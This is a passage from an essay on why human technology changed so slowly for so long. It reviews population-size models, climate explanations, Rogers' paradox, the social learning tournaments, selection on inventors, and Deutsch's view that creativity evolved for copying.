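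Laboratory experiments can test the mechanism directly, because the experimenter decides how many people each learner can watch. Muthukrishna and Henrich review three independent sets of experiments in which successive groups of participants stood in for generations. On difficult enough tasks, skill accumulated when learners had several people to learn from, and learners sometimes combined techniques from more than one of them. In one experiment that began with a generation of experts, skill fell faster and settled at a lower level when later learners had access to fewer people. Group size made little difference on easy tasks. The experiments show that a network can limit what modern minds achieve, but not that it did so 200,000 years ago.

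### The critics

Vaesen and colleagues criticize both the assumptions of the population models and their fit to the evidence. The effect of population size on skill depends on how people choose whom to copy. It disappears if everyone learns only from a parent or copies whatever most people do. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that parents do much of the teaching and that later learning takes many forms, so we can't assume that people in the past copied the best expert.

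Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. In a version of his model, people sometimes learn from their parents and otherwise from the best expert. Skill then changes more slowly, but the population needed to maintain it stays the same. That result holds only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents, which seems optimistic. An earlier discussion in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* also cites work in which more realistic assumptions weaken the effect of population, and reports of small populations that kept very complex technology.

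Another objection is that the models leave out some ways people can respond to a loss of skill, such as practising more. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets, then loses some members to disease and catches only 90. The group might keep using nets, since it has fewer people to feed.

Vaesen and colleagues think the Tasmanian case is weak too. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have abandoned, and making one involved little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. If this is right, the loss of bone points cannot have come from a general inability to maintain difficult skills. The argument doesn't explain why Tasmanian and mainland toolkits differed, but much of the difference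 could consist of tools that mainland Australians invented after the separation.

The genetic evidence for the Powell simulation has also become less convincing. Newer estimates of past population size suggest that elaborate tools and art appeared in Africa while the population was falling, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and in Europe when the population was at a historic low. These estimates may be wrong too, but if different genetic methods produce opposite results, neither strongly supports a theory about population.

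Vaesen and colleagues then reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation. Two of them, Kline and Boyd's and a study of 45 small-scale societies that produced their own food, found that larger populations had more complex technology. The other six found no such relationship once they accounted for rival explanations, and four of those found that only environmental risk mattered. Both positive results come from people who grew food. Larger farming societies often have specialists who spend more time on fewer skills, so specialisation could have produced the relationship.

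Boyd and colleagues partly answer the negative results. They point out that an earlier survey that found no effect drew mainly on peoples of northern North America, who were often in contact with one another. The size of a named group is then a poor guide to how many people its members could learn from. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because critics can rarely measure contact among people who lived long ago.

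Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) responded in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the critics had misunderstood the models, misdescribed several lines of research and ignored much of the evidence. Shennan, Thomas and Kline also signed the response. The critics held their position in *Reply to Henrich et al* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), whose full title calls the Tasmanian effect a red herring.

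The critics have the stronger case against population size as a general explanation, because most of the surveys that tested it against a rival explanation went against it. But even if they are right, slow technological change would not necessarily be a sign of weak inventiveness, because capable people sometimes lose valuable technology and fail to rebuild it, as the Polar Inuit did.

### Explosions without better minds

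The discussion so far has treated the number of inventions per person as fixed, but it may depend on how much people already know. If new tools come from combining old ones, a small toolkit offers few combinations to try. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, 100 make 4,950, and 1,000 make almost half a million.

Combining existing techniques into new ones could produce a long standstill followed by an explosion, even if the size of the population and its members' abilities stayed the same. Suppose that in each generation people turn one in every 100,000 possible pairs into a new technique, and that they never forget anything. Starting with ten techniques, they take about 55,000 years to find the next one and about 270,000 years to reach twenty. Each further doubling takes roughly half as long as the one before. Going from 1,280 techniques to 2,560 takes only about 2,000 years, and by about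 530,000 years after the start the number is growing without limit.

Economists have used combinatorial models to explain the Industrial Revolution, and such a model can reproduce the growth of world output over the past 2,000 years. This fit is only modest evidence for the model, because many accelerating curves would fit the same figures. The date of the explosion also depends on the success rate the modeller chooses. With one success in 10,000 pairs, the explosion in the example would come after about 53,000 years instead of 530,000.

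If people in the same example also forget one technique in a thousand each generation, a toolkit of fewer than about 200 techniques shrinks, because losses outnumber new combinations, while a larger one grows faster and faster. Two equally able populations could therefore have opposite histories because one began with more knowledge or got some from its neighbours. Combinatorial growth can explain an acceleration once people have enough techniques to combine, but something else has to explain how a population that forgets techniques reaches that point.

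### Did the climate hold people back?

Slow breeding is a poor explanation of why early humans stayed few, because populations can grow quickly. Richerson and colleagues calculate that a population growing at up to 1 per cent a year would rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the number its environment can support in about 920 years. If an invention doubled that number, the population would nearly reach the new limit in about 460 years. Something must therefore have kept the limit itself low for a very long time.

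They propose that the climate did so, together with competitors and prey. During the last ice age, temperatures repeatedly swung within centuries or millennia, and ocean sediments suggest that these swings were stronger than in earlier ice ages. Because culture changes faster than genes, people may have adapted more quickly than lions, wolves and other predators of the same prey when the swings intensified between about 70,000 and 50,000 years ago. Larger human populations could then have sustained more complex tools.

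Successful hunting could also have slowed change. Richerson and colleagues suggest that Africa's early complex tools were short-lived because skilled hunters killed too many animals and the human population then collapsed. In western Eurasia, complex tools lasted for tens of thousands of years, perhaps because game could breed undisturbed in the far north-east of the continent, where it was too cold for people to live.

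They add that the same environment might support either of two stable conditions. In one, a large population can maintain complex tools, which provide enough food to keep it large. In the other, a small population with simple tools has too few people to improve them, so it stays small. A long run of good years could move a population from the second condition to the first, and a long run of bad years could move it back. Its technology would then depend on its history as well as on its people's abilities and surroundings.

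The climate may also explain when farming began. Even in the Middle East, where farming developed early and quickly, people took a few thousand years to go from making some use of crops to depending on them almost completely. During the ice age, the climate would have changed several times in such a period. It has been much steadier for the past 11,500 years, so people could keep improving the same crops.

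This explains farming better than it explains the slow change before it. Large-brained people in Africa and Eurasia lived through an earlier warm period between two ice ages and went on making much the same stone tools. A steady climate may have been necessary for farming, but warmth alone was evidently not enough. Richerson and colleagues call the late part of the ice ages a "great puzzle". They note that the climate between 250,000 and 75,000 years ago differed only subtly from that of the last ice age, when technology changed so much. They leave open the possibility that a genetic limit on the mind lasted until about 50,000 years ago, or that the stronger swings in climate favoured genes for faster innovation.

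### Telling limited minds from limited networks

People with modern minds can have simple tools. Richerson and colleagues cite evidence that the first Australians lived at low densities and kept making stone tools of a much older style for thousands of years. No one doubts they were as capable as people elsewhere. Simple tools are therefore weak evidence of simple minds, but the Australian case cannot show that people 300,000 years ago were equally capable.

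Reversals are more informative, because a gene that improves the mind would not normally vanish when a population shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours, whereas a complex technology might. If tools repeatedly became more complex when groups were in contact and simpler when they were isolated, that would suggest that limited networks, rather than limited minds, held back innovation. The short-lived traditions of southern Africa fit this pattern, provided that the people who came later were descended from the toolmakers. But they are not evidence about earlier periods. The makers of the first handaxes had much smaller brains than ours and might have been held back by limited minds, even if limited networks were what held back people 100,000 years ago.

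The order in which people lost skills would also help. In Henrich's model, people who become isolated lose the skills that are hardest to learn and keep the easy ones. Henrich hopes experiments can estimate how far learners typically fall short with different tools and skills, and how much their results vary. Archaeologists could then check whether the hardest skills disappeared first. If people dropped easy and hard skills alike, changes in what they needed would be a better explanation.

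The best evidence that minds were limited would be a large population that kept in contact over long distances for thousands of years, in a favourable climate, and added nothing to its technology. Archaeologists can look for contact by tracing stone or shells to their sources. A genetic change that affected the brain and spread just before tools improved in several regions would also support this explanation, especially if contact between those regions had not increased. The main obstacle is that nobody yet has reliable figures for population and contact. Genetic estimates disagree about whether populations were rising or falling at the crucial times, and Richerson and colleagues complain that archaeologists rarely try to measure how fast technology changed.

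## Would selection favour an inventor whom others can copy?

Suppose a hunter invents a better snare. The time and failed attempts mean the inventor raises 2 per cent fewer children, but anyone who uses the snare raises 5 per cent more. Overall, the inventor raises about 3 per cent more children than they would have without it. If everyone else copies the snare immediately, they raise the full 5 per cent more, because they didn't have to develop it. Selection depends on how people do relative to one another, so it works against the inventor, even though the inventor is better off than before.

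The outcome depends on how far and how fast the snare spreads. If only the inventor's camp copies it, and the camp is a small part of the population, the inventor is 3 per cent ahead of nearly everyone. If everyone eventually copies it, the inventor has to be the only user for long enough to make up for the loss from developing it, which on these figures is more than two-fifths of the time. Failed projects make this harder. If only one project in ten produced a working snare and each project meant a 2 per cent loss, even a lifetime's exclusive use of one snare would not make up for the loss from ten projects.

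### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988) showed that copying can spread through a population without making it any better off. Rogers imagined an animal, the "snerdwump", whose environment changes from time to time. Some snerdwumps are individual learners, who always find the right behaviour but lose some fitness in the process. The others are copiers, who imitate a randomly chosen member of the previous generation.

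*Modeling Cultural Evolution* (McElreath and Henrich, 2006) gives a version with simpler algebra. The right behaviour adds *b* to a learner's payoff, and learning it alone subtracts *c*, so individual learners gain *b* − *c*. Copying subtracts nothing, but only a share *q* of copiers end up with the right behaviour, so copiers gain *bq* on average.

To find *q*, let *p* be the share of copiers in the population and *u* the chance that the environment changes in a given generation, which makes all existing behaviour useless. A copier gets the right behaviour only if the environment has stayed the same and the individual it copied was right. That individual was either an individual learner, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability *q*. So, once *q* has settled down,

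*q* = (1 − *u*)[(1 − *p*) + *pq*]

which rearranges to

*q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) / (1 − (1 − *u*)*p*)

The table shows what happens if *b* is 0.5, *c* is 0.2 and the environment has a 10 per cent chance of changing each generation.

| Share of copiers | Share of copiers who are right | Copier's gain | Individual learner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| One-half | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
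| Five-sixths | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Copiers do well while they are rare, because nearly everyone they copy has checked the environment recently. As they become more common, they more often copy other copiers, whose information may be many generations old. Selection stops changing the mix when both types gain the same amount, so *bq* = *b* − *c*, or *q* = 1 − *c*/*b*. Here *q* is 0.6, and the formula gives a population that is five-sixths copiers.

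At that point everyone gains 0.30 on average, the same as if nobody copied. This result, known as Rogers' paradox, conflicts with the common assumption that culture must have raised average fitness if natural selection produced the capacity for it.

Individual learners persist in the model because they do better than copiers when their share of the population falls below one-sixth. Selection then raises their share, but only back to one-sixth. In a more stable environment, this share is much lower. If the chance of change is 1 per cent per generation instead of 10, only about one snerdwump in 66 learns for itself. The share of copiers who are right is still 60 per cent, because the extra copiers cancel out the benefit of the greater stability.

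### Checking and improving what one copies

Human culture plainly helps people survive, so the model must leave out something important. Rogers listed four omissions: in the model, successful individuals are no more likely than others to be imitated, copiers don't prefer useful behaviour, nobody improves on what they copy, and nobody chooses how to learn based on the quality of the available information.

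Changing only the last of these removes the paradox. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) added individuals who copy first, then work out the answer for themselves if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. In the example above, a population of these critical learners would always end up with the right behaviour. They would copy successfully nine times in ten and learn individually the other time, at a reduced gain, for an average gain of 0.48. A pure copier who joined them would gain only 0.45, so pure copying could not spread unless checking a behaviour reduced the critical learners' average gain by more than 0.03. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning resists rival strategies unless copying is very unreliable, the environment changes very often, or copying reduces fitness much more than individual learning does.

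This makes culture useful again, but it does little to favour inventors. Suppose a mutation halves the fitness lost to individual learning, from 0.2 to 0.1. Someone who always learns alone gains 0.1 from it. A critical learner, who needs to learn alone only one time in ten, gains 0.01. In this example, selection for being good at working things out is therefore ten times weaker among critical learners.

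Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson resolved the paradox another way in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995). They showed that copying can raise average fitness if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate, but not if it only spares people the effort of learning for themselves. A person who copies a fairly good snare and then adjusts it may get a better snare than someone who starts with a piece of cord. Selection is then more likely to favour people who can improve what they copy. However, such improvement seems hard to get started. Many animals learn from one another, but as Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out, most of what they learn is behaviour that each could work out alone.

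### The social learning tournaments

Models like these compare only a few strategies, all chosen by the modeller. For *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell and colleagues instead offered a €10,000 prize and invited anyone to submit a strategy. They received 104 entries, most of them from academics.

Each strategy controlled simulated agents who could perform 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent chose one of three moves:

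- *Innovate* taught it a randomly chosen behaviour that it did not know, with an accurate payoff.
- *Observe* showed it what one or more other agents were doing, with some errors.
- *Exploit* performed a behaviour that it knew and earned the payoff.

An agent could not earn in a round it spent learning. Each agent had a 2 per cent chance of dying in each round. Agents with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements, which inherited their strategy. Every strategy first played every other in pairs, and the best ten then competed together under a wide range of conditions.

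Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap submitted the winner, *discountmachine*. Both it and the runner-up learned almost entirely by observing. *Discountmachine* also gave less weight to old information, especially when payoffs were changing quickly. When the organisers reprogrammed it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

Copying's success surprised the organisers because innovating took no longer than observing and was more accurate. In the first stage, 53 per cent of observations taught the agent no new behaviour, mostly because it already knew the one it saw. Copying still won because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. If payoffs follow the kind of distribution used in the tournament and average 1, a randomly chosen behaviour is worth 1 on average, while the best of five is worth about 2.3. A copier benefits from this selection without trying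 the other four. Copying did poorly in simulations where copiers could not benefit from other agents' choices.

The finalists that did best in the competition tended to produce the lowest average payoffs when Rendell and colleagues let each of the ten fill a population on its own. Populations of pure copiers could keep their payoffs high only because copying errors occasionally introduced new behaviours. When the researchers removed those errors, *discountmachine* still won the competition, because its rivals introduced new behaviours.

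This is good evidence that selection can favour copying over random trial and error even when copying saves no time or effort. It is weaker evidence about inventive minds, because no agent could be good at inventing. Agents invented by picking one of 100 techniques at random, which is not how a person looks for a better snare. They also gained nothing from being copied.

*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports a later tournament that came closer to real invention. Its simulated agents could also spend a round improving a behaviour they already knew. About ten improvements were enough to raise a behaviour's payoff above that of the best unimproved one. Agents that observed the behaviour acquired the improvements too.

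Everyone did better in populations with a history of improvement, but the agents who made the improvements did not generally benefit. The exceptions were strategies that improved behaviours selectively, including the top four of the 51 entries. They gained when they could use the better behaviour for long enough before others copied it, the same head start the inventor of the snare needed. One successful entry waited until its agents were old, when they had less future income to lose.

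Inventing became less worthwhile as behaviour improved, because each further improvement added less and time spent inventing meant giving up a larger benefit from using existing behaviour. Miu and colleagues found that individuals with a very simple strategy, observing once and then using whatever they had learned for life, did worse than the clever improvers at first but could displace them once behaviour was highly refined. If human evolution worked the same way, selection for improving technology would have been strongest when technology was simple and would have weakened as it accumulated. But the simulations assume that each behaviour can be improved only up to a maximum and that people cannot combine two techniques into a third. Without those assumptions, invention could stay worthwhile for longer.

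### What could still reward an inventor?

Neither tournament included families, reputations or rival groups. Any of these might let an inventor recover the cost of inventing.

An inventor's relatives carry many of the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives can spread if *rB* > *C*, where *C* is how many fewer children the helper raises, *B* is how many more the relative raises, and *r* is how closely they are related. Suppose inventing a technique means raising 0.2 fewer children on average, and using it means raising 0.1 more. The inventor also uses it, so the inventor's net loss is 0.1. If two siblings (*r* = ½) and four cousins (*r* = ⅛) use it too, their gains weighted by relatedness add up to 0.15, which exceeds the inventor's loss, so selection favours inventing. If everyone in the region copies the technique, however, the relatives have no advantage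 over their competitors, and the inventor raises 0.2 fewer children than the others do.

Gains to relatives therefore matter most where neighbours are mostly family and outsiders seldom visit. Gains to a larger group are less likely to make selection favour inventors. McElreath and Henrich explain that migration steadily mixes genes between large groups, whereas common descent keeps families genetically different from one another.

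Learners may also reward the people they learn from. In *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, Henrich (2009) describes a theory of prestige that he developed with Francisco Gil-White. In this theory, learners offer skilled people help, small gifts, public praise and support in disputes in return for being allowed to stay close and watch. An inventor can then gain from having imitators, and gain more from having more of them. But learners want to watch whoever is best at a task, and that may not be the person who thought of it. A hunter who copied the snare and sets it more skilfully than its inventor could get most of the prestige.

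The same problem affects the idea that inventors attract mates. Eric Alden Smith's *Why Do Good Hunters Have Higher Reproductive Success?* (2004) reviews five societies in which better hunters had more children than other men, but a man can be an excellent hunter without inventing anything. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The Mating Mind* (2000) that people evolved art, humour and inventive talk partly because these attracted mates. If so, sexual selection could have greatly increased creative capacity without making anyone better at improving tools, since a funny story can attract a mate without having any practical use.

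Inventors can also keep their methods secret. Henrich treats sharing ideas as a cooperative dilemma, in which a group does best if everyone shares but each person does best by learning from others and giving nothing away. Apprenticeship partly solves this. Masters teach a few learners, and in return they may demand years of labour, payment, and a promise not to set up a rival business in the same town. This rewards people who have valuable knowledge, whether or not they invented it. Secrecy therefore strengthens selection for inventing, but it also reduces innovation because new techniques spread more slowly.

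Some societies even make success risky. Henrich found that Mapuche farmers in southern Chile knew little about their neighbours' methods or results. They hid their successes because they believed that other people's envy could cause illness, injury and bad luck. Anyone who took too much interest in another household's affairs could lose their good reputation. In such a community, an inventor may get a better harvest but is unlikely to be admired for it.

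Competition between groups could favour sharing. Henrich argues that groups can encourage sharing through reputation, through punishment, or by treating generosity as a sign of a good partner. The same methods can also enforce secrecy or customs that help nobody, but groups that happen to reward sharing should innovate more and outcompete the rest, spreading the institutions that reward it.

This process mainly selects institutions rather than genes. McElreath and Henrich point out that newcomers can adopt a group's customs but can't change their genes. One group can also imitate another's customs without either group growing or shrinking. Competition between groups could therefore produce much more innovation without any increase in inborn inventiveness. It would favour inventive genes only indirectly, if the institutions it spread gave inventors enough status or help that they raised more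 children.

### Who invents?

Young children are not good at inventing, though we would expect them to be if selection had strongly favoured it from an early age. In *Making tools isn't child's play* (2011), Sarah Beck and colleagues asked children to get a small bucket with a handle out of a tall tube, using a pipe cleaner they could bend into a hook. Three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to think of bending it, and children did not match adults until they were about eight. Yet even the youngest could easily make a hook after watching someone else do it.

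Mark Nielsen and colleagues repeated this kind of test with city children and with children from remote San (Bushman) communities in South Africa. In *Exploring tool innovation* (2014), they report that very few in either group invented the tool. Growing up surrounded by ready-made objects therefore doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

These experiments show that learning to make a tool is much easier for children than inventing it. They are weaker evidence about natural selection, because abilities that mainly benefit adults may develop late. Young children depend on adults who already know what works, so they have little to gain by experimenting. *Where innovations flourish* (2020), by Sheina Lew-Levy and colleagues, suggests that researchers may also underestimate hunter-gatherer children and adolescents, who are often free to play and work with tools away from adults.

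Adults can be poor inventors too, even when their lives depend on it, as Franklin's crew found in the Arctic. Henrich also describes Robert Burke's expedition across Australia in 1860. When supplies ran out, three men tried and failed to devise traps for birds and rats, and could not work out how to catch fish in the creek they were following. Only one survived, because an Aboriginal group took him in.

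We know little about who invents in small-scale societies, because anthropologists seldom see an invention happen and the people who use a tool may not know who invented it. Better records exist for online programming contests in which entrants could reuse one another's code. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that new code made up at least half the lines in only 3.8 per cent of entries, and that half of all entries were almost identical to the current leader. Most entrants could write new code, so the figures probably reflect what worked in the contest more than what people were able to do.

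### How strong should selection for inventing be?

Contact with other people both spreads inventions and reduces the advantage of being able to invent. A simple model in Henrich's 2009 paper can be used to estimate the second effect. In it, people either invent a useful technique themselves or learn it from someone they know. Suppose that most people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of inventing it, that one gifted person has a 1 in 10 chance, and that each acquaintance who has the technique has a 1 in 5 chance of passing it on.

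If everyone can learn from only two others, the gifted person, who is a hundred times as inventive as an ordinary person, has about a 10 per cent chance of ending up with the technique, compared with 0.2 per cent for the ordinary person. If everyone can learn from twelve others, the chances are about 92 and 91 per cent, so the extra inventiveness adds less than one percentage point. Henrich concludes from the model that contact increases a group's innovation more than its members' inventiveness does. The model also implies that, unless imitators reward inventors, people in a group with enough contact to innovate quickly gain little from being inventive.

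Copying can be slow, which gives inventors a longer head start. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster supplied lemon juice to the crew of one of his ships, and they stayed healthy while scurvy killed 110 of the 278 men on the others. The British Navy did not adopt the remedy until 1795. By contrast, Iowa farmers took only 13 years to switch almost completely to hybrid corn, which yielded 20 per cent more than older varieties. Stone Age bands that rarely met may have copied slowly, as the navy did. If so, selection for inventing was probably strongest in small, isolated groups of relatives, which are also the groups most likely to lose what their members invented.

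Even weak selection can make a gene variant common, given enough time. Suppose a variant raises its carrier's chance of making one useful invention in a lifetime from 5 to 10 per cent, and that people who make such an invention have, on balance, 2 per cent more surviving children than others. The variant's average advantage is then a tenth of a per cent. It would take about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, which is less time than our species has existed. But inventiveness presumably depends on many variants with smaller effects, each of which would spread more slowly. The advantage could also disappear if carriers who never invent anything useful had even slightly fewer surviving children than non-carriers.

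In theory, then, selection for inventing should usually be weak, and it may often be zero or negative. It would be strong if failed attempts did inventors little harm, if others were slow to copy successful ones, or if imitators reliably gave the inventor something in return. It would also be strong if conditions changed so often that old solutions kept failing, because there would be little worth copying.

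Selection for intelligence in general could still have been strong. Many problems have answers that nobody else can use, such as where a wounded antelope has gone or whether a rival is lying. The person who solves such a problem keeps the benefit, so selection could strongly favour the ability to reason about it. The same ability might then help people invent snares, and inventiveness would have spread as a by-product. Deutsch's theory that creativity evolved because people needed it to copy one another also avoids the inventor's problem, since a person who copies well keeps the benefit.

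## Did creativity evolve for copying rather than inventing?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that creativity evolved because people needed it to learn what others already knew, and that the ability to invent was a by-product. By "creativity" he means the ability to think of new explanations and improve them by criticism. If he is right, people could have been fully able to invent for hundreds of thousands of years and hardly ever invented anything.

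The argument, in a chapter called "The Evolution of Creativity", runs roughly as follows:

1. Inventing takes creativity.
2. While creativity was evolving, technology changed so slowly that in most generations nobody benefited from an innovation.
3. The benefits of innovation therefore cannot explain why creativity evolved.
4. Learning from others also takes creativity, because a learner can see what people do but not the ideas behind it. The learner has to guess those ideas and test the guesses.
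5. Guessing an existing idea and thinking of a new one use the same mental process, so selection for learning also produced the ability to invent.
6. Early societies punished novelty and rewarded people who did what others expected, which strengthened selection for creative learners.

*Book Review*, a 2021 summary of the book, quotes the passage where Deutsch combines these steps to explain both why creativity was useful when there was almost no innovation and how people can pass on ideas whose content the recipient never observes.

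### Memes and static societies

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for an idea that affects its holders' behaviour and can pass from one person to another. In *The Evolution of Culture*, a 1994 essay that he later reworked for the book, Deutsch stresses that cells copy genes physically, whereas nobody can read an idea out of someone else's brain, so each learner has to reconstruct it. Learners also think of variations and may prefer their own version, so it is surprising that any meme stays the same for many generations.

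Deutsch thinks a meme can last either because people understand it and find it useful, which he calls "rational", or because it stops people from questioning it, which he calls "anti-rational". For example, people who understand that a fruit is poisonous may go on to poison their enemies with it, or find that small doses work as a medicine, and their society will change. A taboo on the fruit would protect people just as well without giving them these ideas.

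A static society is one that changes too slowly for its members to notice. Deutsch argues that such societies consist mostly of anti-rational memes, though he accepts that presumably none has been completely static.

Part of the theory comes from the psychologist Susan Blackmore, whose *Evolution and Memes* (2001) describes the human brain as a selective imitation device. In her account, once some of our ancestors could imitate, it was an advantage to copy the best imitators and mate with them, so genes for better imitation spread. Deutsch agrees with her that brains evolved to replicate memes, an idea he says "must be true" (quoted in *Memetics*, 2023). But in *Memes, minds and imagination*, Blackmore treats creativity as the result of memes competing and changing once people could imitate, whereas Deutsch thinks people could not have passed on human memes without already being creative.

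Many scholars reject the comparison between ideas and genes. In the *Conclusion* of *Darwinian Creativity and Memetics*, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner calls the analogies behind it "either wrong or trivial". Deutsch's argument about learning could still hold despite that criticism, because it depends on a difference between ideas and genes.

### What does a learner have to guess?

Suppose a child watches an adult make a fire. The adult chooses a piece of wood, cuts a groove in it, packs the groove with dry kindling and hums. If any of ten features of the demonstration might matter, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of features that do. The child can't test them all, but can rule out most of them by guessing what each action is for. In Rogers' model, copying carries no fitness penalty, whereas in Deutsch's account the copier has to redo much of the inventor's thinking.

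Apes and parrots avoid this problem. In a passage from the chapter, quoted in *The Evolution of Creativity*, Deutsch explains that an ape can copy only actions whose meaning it already knows. He relies on the psychologist Richard Byrne, who argued that apes divide a skill into familiar movements and learn which ones go together by watching repeatedly. Deutsch thinks this method is too limited for complex human skills.

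Language is probably Deutsch's best example. Small children work out most of their language's grammar from what they hear, then say things they have never heard. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 interview, he adds that everyone has a slightly different version of their native language. We would expect these differences if each child reconstructs the language.

But children could do this without a general ability to explain things. Evolution might have given them several narrower abilities, such as a readiness to find grammar in speech or goals in movements. In *Mosaic Cognitive Evolution* (2010), the psychologist Francys Subiaul argued that imitation is a collection of skills. In a 2004 experiment by Subiaul and colleagues, macaques were faster to learn the order in which to touch pictures on a screen after watching another monkey do it. That kind of copying requires no new movements, and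 it probably doesn't require the monkey to explain anything.

Guessing an idea from someone's behaviour may also be much easier than thinking of it unaided. Young children in the pipe-cleaner experiments could copy a hook but not invent one. Deutsch can't easily attribute this failure to their upbringing, since he describes young children in early societies as "cornucopias of creative ideas". Even if copying and inventing use the same mental process, selection for copying might have left people only slightly inventive.

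In *Infinite Stupidity*, the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel argues that copiers probably do better than innovators because innovation is so hard, and he worries that people are becoming docile copiers. Pagel and Deutsch agree that copying is advantageous, but Pagel is more pessimistic, and they disagree about whether being good at copying makes people more inventive.

### Why do children copy useless steps?

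Psychologists have tested how closely people copy, and whether they understand what they are copying. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching* (2005), Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing because a barrier separated the hole from the reward. The demonstrator then got the reward through an opening in the front.

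The chimpanzees tended to copy both steps when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped the useless step when the box was transparent and they could see the barrier. The children usually copied both steps with either box, a tendency psychologists call over-imitation.

The chimpanzees' behaviour doesn't fit well with Deutsch's view of apes. The demonstrator made the same movements with both boxes, so learning which movements go together can't explain why the chimpanzees treated the boxes differently. They must have used what they could see inside. So they did more than reproduce a familiar sequence, though they may not have had an explanation in Deutsch's sense.

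The children's behaviour seems to fit poorly with his view too. *Book Review* quotes him as saying that imitating actions plays only a small and mostly "inessential" role in passing on human memes, yet the children copied actions that had no use.

One explanation is that the children misunderstood how the box worked. In *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil first trained children to point out unnecessary actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it. The children still copied useless steps on unfamiliar puzzle boxes, even under time pressure and after direct warnings. They copied far less when the useless action involved a part that was physically separate from the rest of the box. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result, unless that conflicts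 with their basic knowledge of objects.

Children may also think the useless step is a rule. In *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (2012), Ben Kenward found that children protested when a puppet left the step out, apparently because they thought one should include it whether or not it helped.

Deutsch could accept both explanations, because in both the child is guessing, even if wrongly, what the adult is trying to do. But he could also have explained a child who skipped the useless step, by saying that the child had guessed its purpose correctly. By his own standard, a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning hard to adjust to fit whatever happens, so over-imitation is weak evidence for his theory. It does show that children are strongly inclined to copy in detail, which any theory based on cultural learning would predict.

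It is less clear whether all children share this inclination. In *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman Children* (2010), Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli report similar behaviour in children from Brisbane and from remote San communities in southern Africa, regardless of the child's age or whether the child knew the adult. But in *Cultural variation in the use of overimitation* (2015), Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found that Aka hunter-gatherer children in the Congo Basin copied useless steps surprisingly rarely. Aka families give children a great deal of freedom, so how closely children copy may depend on culture.

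### Can people copy well without understanding?

*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), by Maxime Derex and colleagues, tested whether people could improve a device without understanding it. The device was a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Participants moved the weights to try to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each had five attempts, and each new participant saw the previous one's last two arrangements and their speeds.

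Over chains of five participants, the wheels became faster, but later participants understood them no better than earlier ones, as measured by how well they judged which of two wheels would be faster. In another version, participants could also pass on a written theory, but their understanding still didn't improve. A wheel's speed depended on how far its weights were from the centre and how they were balanced around it. The theories tended to cover only one of these, and people who inherited such a theory paid less attention to the other.

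This is good evidence that a technology can improve while its users remain wrong about how it works. The cooks who detoxify manioc without knowing about cyanide are a real-life example, and Deutsch himself says that static societies passed on useful practices without the reasons for them. But the experiment does not show that people can copy without guessing, because the participants had theories and used them to choose what to try next.

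The experiment also didn't test the kind of copying that Deutsch considers difficult, because anyone can see where four weights are and put them back in the same places. A fairer test would be to teach people a skill whose important features are hard to see, and prevent them from thinking about its purpose, perhaps with a distracting task. If they still learned it accurately, that would cast serious doubt on his claim that faithful copying takes creativity.

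The timing is another difficulty. Deutsch told Sana that *Homo erectus* must have been creative, and that creativity may be as much as two million years old. But by Paige and Perreault's count, toolmaking before about 600,000 years ago was barely harder than what beginners can work out alone, so copying it would have required little creativity. *Homo erectus* may have had harder things to learn, such as how to tend a fire or behave in a group, but archaeologists have little evidence of how people learned them.

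### Did early societies punish novelty?

Deutsch infers from how slowly early societies changed that they suppressed new ideas. In the 1994 essay, he imagines someone in a static society who thinks of a slightly easier way to grow food. That person would tell others, who would tell their families, and within a few generations such improvements would transform the society. Since this did not happen, he concludes that people must have hardly ever had such ideas, and that something in their upbringing must have prevented them. He writes in the book that we can deduce "without historical research" that every society before the modern West either was static or soon ended.

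This does not follow, because people can also lose useful ideas that everybody liked, as the Polar Inuit lost the kayak. Small populations, inaccurate copying and an unstable climate could all have kept technology simple without any suppression. In a footnote to the 2019 essay, Deutsch dismisses population as the main factor by comparing ancient Athens with the rest of the world. Athens shows that population isn't the only factor, but it was a literate farming society, so it is weak evidence about whether scattered bands of hunter-gatherers could keep what they invented.

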